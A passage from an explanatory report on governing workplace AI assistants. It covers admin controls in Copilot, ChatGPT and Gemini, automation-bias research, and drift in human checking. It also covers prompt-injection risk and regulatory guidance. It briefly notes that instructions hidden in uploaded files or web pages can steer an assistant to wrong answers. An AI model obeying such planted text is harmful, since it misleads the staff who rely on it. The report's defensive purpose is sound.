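The rule also needs to make someone responsible for correcting false claims. When someone reports the false claim, the deputy head corrects the review, looks for copies in other files and in the assistant's memory, and tells everyone who used the claim in a decision. She should replace the sentence instead of crossing it out, because the assistant may receive the text without the strikethrough.

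### What administrators can switch off in Copilot

Software can enforce some of these rules, so that buyers don't have to remember them. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an administrator can turn web search off for chosen users or groups. If nobody configures the policy, Microsoft generally leaves web search on, except for US government customers on a separate cloud service. Its documentation also describes an option to block web search only when Copilot is working with company data, which is close to the separate workspace the invented department wants. Microsoft has since merged the tabs mentioned in that option, so an administrator should test what the option now does.

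Users can also turn web search on or off themselves, and in July 2026 Microsoft (2026) made their choice apply across devices. They can't override an administrator who has turned it off. Microsoft says they may then see a message that the lack of web information "may affect relevance". Copilot still answers, so a buyer who asks about a certificate could get an answer based on an old brochure.

An administrator may prefer to block particular websites. In July, Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026) announced that organisations could exclude up to 1,000 domains from Copilot's web answers. In Topedia's blog post *Domain Exclusion for Web grounding in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an engineer who works with Microsoft's products describes a test in which a blocked site disappeared from Copilot's answer about a minute after he uploaded the blocklist. On 12 August he added that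 Microsoft had temporarily withdrawn the feature. Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2025), a roadmap entry last updated on 1 September, lists it as rolling out again.

Even when a list of blocked sites works, it can only name sites that somebody already distrusts. Nobody would have thought to block Germain's little-visited website before he invented the hot-dog contest. For certificates, a list of permitted sites would suit the department better, because it could contain only the certifiers' registers.

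Microsoft is also testing a way to keep external email out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes it as off by default, and the company has postponed its general release from January to June 2027. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tried the preview on a message from Google about payments. The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The block applies to old mail as well as new, so users may suddenly get different answers to the same question.

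Copilot treats a message as external if the sender's domain differs from the organisation's own. A sister company on a separate Microsoft account therefore counts as external, even if the two have formally linked their accounts. A supplier's message that a colleague forwards would presumably count as internal. Copilot also still reads documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, where a buyer may have saved the supplier's brochure, so the department still has to sort its folders by author.

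Microsoft's *DLP to safeguard sensitive data from external web search* (2026) describes another setting, which stops Copilot from including sensitive data in web searches. It could keep a contract price from leaving the company, but it doesn't filter out false claims from the web.

### What administrators can switch off in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI divides its controls differently, with web search covered in *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* and connections to other services in *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Its *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter setting for people who handle sensitive data.

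| Setting | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web search off | Stops searches for a workspace or a role, even if the user asks for one | Custom versions of ChatGPT from outside the organisation; connected mail and files |
| Limits on app actions | Can let an app read but not write, and keep newly added actions off | False claims in whatever the app reads |
| Limits on content | Can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, or emails with chosen sensitivity labels | Single folders within a drive; labels on attachments |
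| Lockdown Mode | Restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages; disables agent mode and deep research | Planted instructions in stored pages and uploaded files; memory; apps that an administrator has left on |

Apps are on by default in ChatGPT Business, but new apps are generally off by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. A small firm that has never opened the settings page may therefore have more connections than a large one.

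If the invented department used ChatGPT with Google Drive, it would need a separate shared drive for suppliers' brochures, because administrators can't exclude single folders.

Lockdown Mode is mainly a defence against data theft. OpenAI acknowledges that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still lead to an incorrect answer. The mode may even make outdated answers more likely, because it restricts ChatGPT to stored pages. On personal accounts and the Business accounts that customers set up themselves, users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so a rule that relies on it works only if they leave it on.

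Google has divided its Gemini controls in a similar way. In 2025, Workspace administrators could turn the Gemini app on or off for a group of staff, and could separately decide whether it could access Gmail and Drive. Cutting off that access does not stop a buyer from uploading documents herself.

Administrators should also test whether the settings work. For 33 minutes on 3 October 2025, some ChatGPT features in Enterprise and Edu workspaces were missing or "unexpectedly enabled even when toggled off", according to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI advises administrators who change a content restriction to ask a member to try one permitted item and one restricted item. The invented department could repeat that test every month with its harmless invented fact.

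### Whether accountability makes people check

People could take a promise not to blame them as permission to be careless. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found some support for holding people to account. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

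Making people accountable has not had a consistent effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. In the hiring experiment *Check the box!*, reminding people that they were responsible for the decision didn't make them check more either.

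The kind of accountability may explain some of these differences. The review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) concludes that accountability encourages careful thinking when people know in advance that they will have to explain how they reached a decision, to someone whose views they don't know. If they do know that person's views, they tend to move towards them.

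In the invented department, the manager who countersigns a renewal could ask, "How did you check the certificate?" She shouldn't first mention that she hopes to keep the supplier. She should judge buyers on whether they checked the register, even if a forged entry fooled them or they skipped the check and happened to be right. The department can ask buyers to explain their checks and still promise not to punish anyone for reporting a bad answer.

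The department should also look at what it already holds buyers accountable for. If it appraises them on renewals completed per week, they are accountable for speed, and a sentence in the rule about responsibility is unlikely to outweigh that.

### Getting used to getting away with it

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in a December 2025 essay that organisations are gradually accepting unsafe uses of AI because most of them turn out well. Willison (2025) quotes the essay in a short post with the same title, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger says that companies treat a model's output as reliable although it is unpredictable and attackers sometimes influence it. They then relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time", confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison wonders whether anyone will care until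 prompt injection causes economic harm large enough to make headlines.

Rehberger takes the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, engineers and managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. On the cold morning of Challenger's launch, a seal failed and seven people died.

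The buyers' run of sound answers is weak evidence of safety, just as NASA's earlier flights were. But NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals, whereas a buyer who doesn't check an answer never finds out how close she came to a mistake. The purchasing department therefore has less warning than NASA did, though planted errors partly make up for this.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed their procedures, and that formal reviews had covered the growing damage. A written rule therefore can't prevent drift by itself. The invented department could grant 50 exceptions, all signed and dated, and end up with no second-source check. This is why its approvals lapse and the deputy head publishes the number of exceptions.

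The Challenger analogy is weaker where relaxing a check is sensible, as it is for a $300 order of gloves. People also study Challenger because it failed. Organisations that relaxed a rule and turned out to be right get far less attention, so famous accidents can't show how often relaxing a rule ends badly. Rehberger gives examples but doesn't measure how many organisations are gradually relaxing their checks.

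Relaxing a check can fairly be called a decision, rather than drift, if someone settled beforehand what evidence would justify it. For example, the department might agree to drop the second source for small orders if 200 checked answers contain no more than two errors. It is drift if the buyers stop checking merely because nobody has complained. A decision to relax should apply only to checks for accidental errors, since an attacker can wait until the checks have stopped.

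The *Secure By Design roundup* (2026), from the security consultancy Shostack + Associates, praises Rehberger's essay and connects it with Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when the parts of a complicated system depend closely on one another, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even if everyone is careful. If he is right, the department has to limit the number of connections as well as watch for drift.

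### Signs of drift that a manager can count

The deputy head needs figures that would change if people became less careful, and some of these come from the software. According to Microsoft, Copilot logs every web query and lets administrators trace it to its question and answer, so she can see whether buyers are using web search to compare bids. She should tell the buyers that she looks at these logs.

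| Sign | Where the number comes from | What should worry her |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions granted | Written exceptions | The same exception three times in a month |
| Sources opened | Clicks on the links beside warnings | Fewer clicks for the same number of warnings |
| Second sources recorded | 50 files picked at random each month | A clear fall |
| Planted errors missed | Small, regular tests | More misses on errors of similar difficulty |
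| Forbidden web searches | Copilot's query log | Any that nobody can explain |
| Bad answers reported | The reporting address | None at all |

A small change could easily be due to chance, such as a fall from 45 of 50 files recording a second source in January to 42 of 50 in June. A fall from 45 to 36 is probably not due to chance.

A lack of reports is the easiest sign to misread, because it looks like good news. Suppose the department still gets one harmful claim per working day, and buyers notice and report 15% of them. The deputy head should then receive about three reports a month, and the chance of her receiving none for two months is about one in 400. If that happens, the assistant may have improved, but more likely the buyers have stopped noticing or reporting errors. She can plant a few errors to find out which.

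Buyers can also improve some of these figures without being more careful, for example by clicking on a source and closing it straight away. Catching a planted error without reading the answer is much harder, so the deputy head should give the most weight to the planted-error tests, although they produce the fewest results.

### What official guidance asks

Official guidance supports most of these duties but leaves the details to the organisation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance concentrates on prompt injection, recommends fixed limits on what a model can do. It also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and use of tools so that staff can spot suspicious activity. These logs would help the department trace a bad answer, but they wouldn't record whether a buyer believed it.

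OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, used to give over-reliance its own entry in its top ten for language models. The 2025 edition covers it under misinformation. OWASP recommends that people check outputs against trusted outside sources, and that organisations train reviewers not to rely too much on AI.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises against letting a model's answers trigger payments or emails without checks. The invented department's automatic reorders could still be acceptable, because the order system compares each value with the contract. But the centre also advises having a qualified person or trusted source check any answer that affects safety, money, security or an organisation's legal position. Taken literally, this advice would cover all 1,000 of the department's daily answers, including the one about gloves.

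### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically on the output. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment and credit decisions, and some safety components in products. An assistant that helps someone buy seals would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the same company used it to rank job applicants.

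Amendments now in force have delayed those duties until 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment (to 2 December 2027) and 12 months for AI in regulated products (to 2 August 2028).

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. But the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the European Commission a new power to limit several duties, including the one in Article 14, for some products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection.

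Awareness of automation bias may also help less than legislators hoped, since most of the people who used the AI in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed its errors and still did far worse than people working alone. A provider could meet all of Article 14's requirements on automation bias and still sell a system whose users accept its errors.

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 matters more to the invented department, because it covers ordinary assistants as well as high-risk systems. It applies both to organisations that use AI and to those that supply it. The original version required them to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still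 take into account what their staff already know and how they will use the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. Planted errors followed by a two-minute debriefing would probably count as a supporting measure, but so might a yearly course like the hospital's, which made no visible difference in Ho and colleagues' study.
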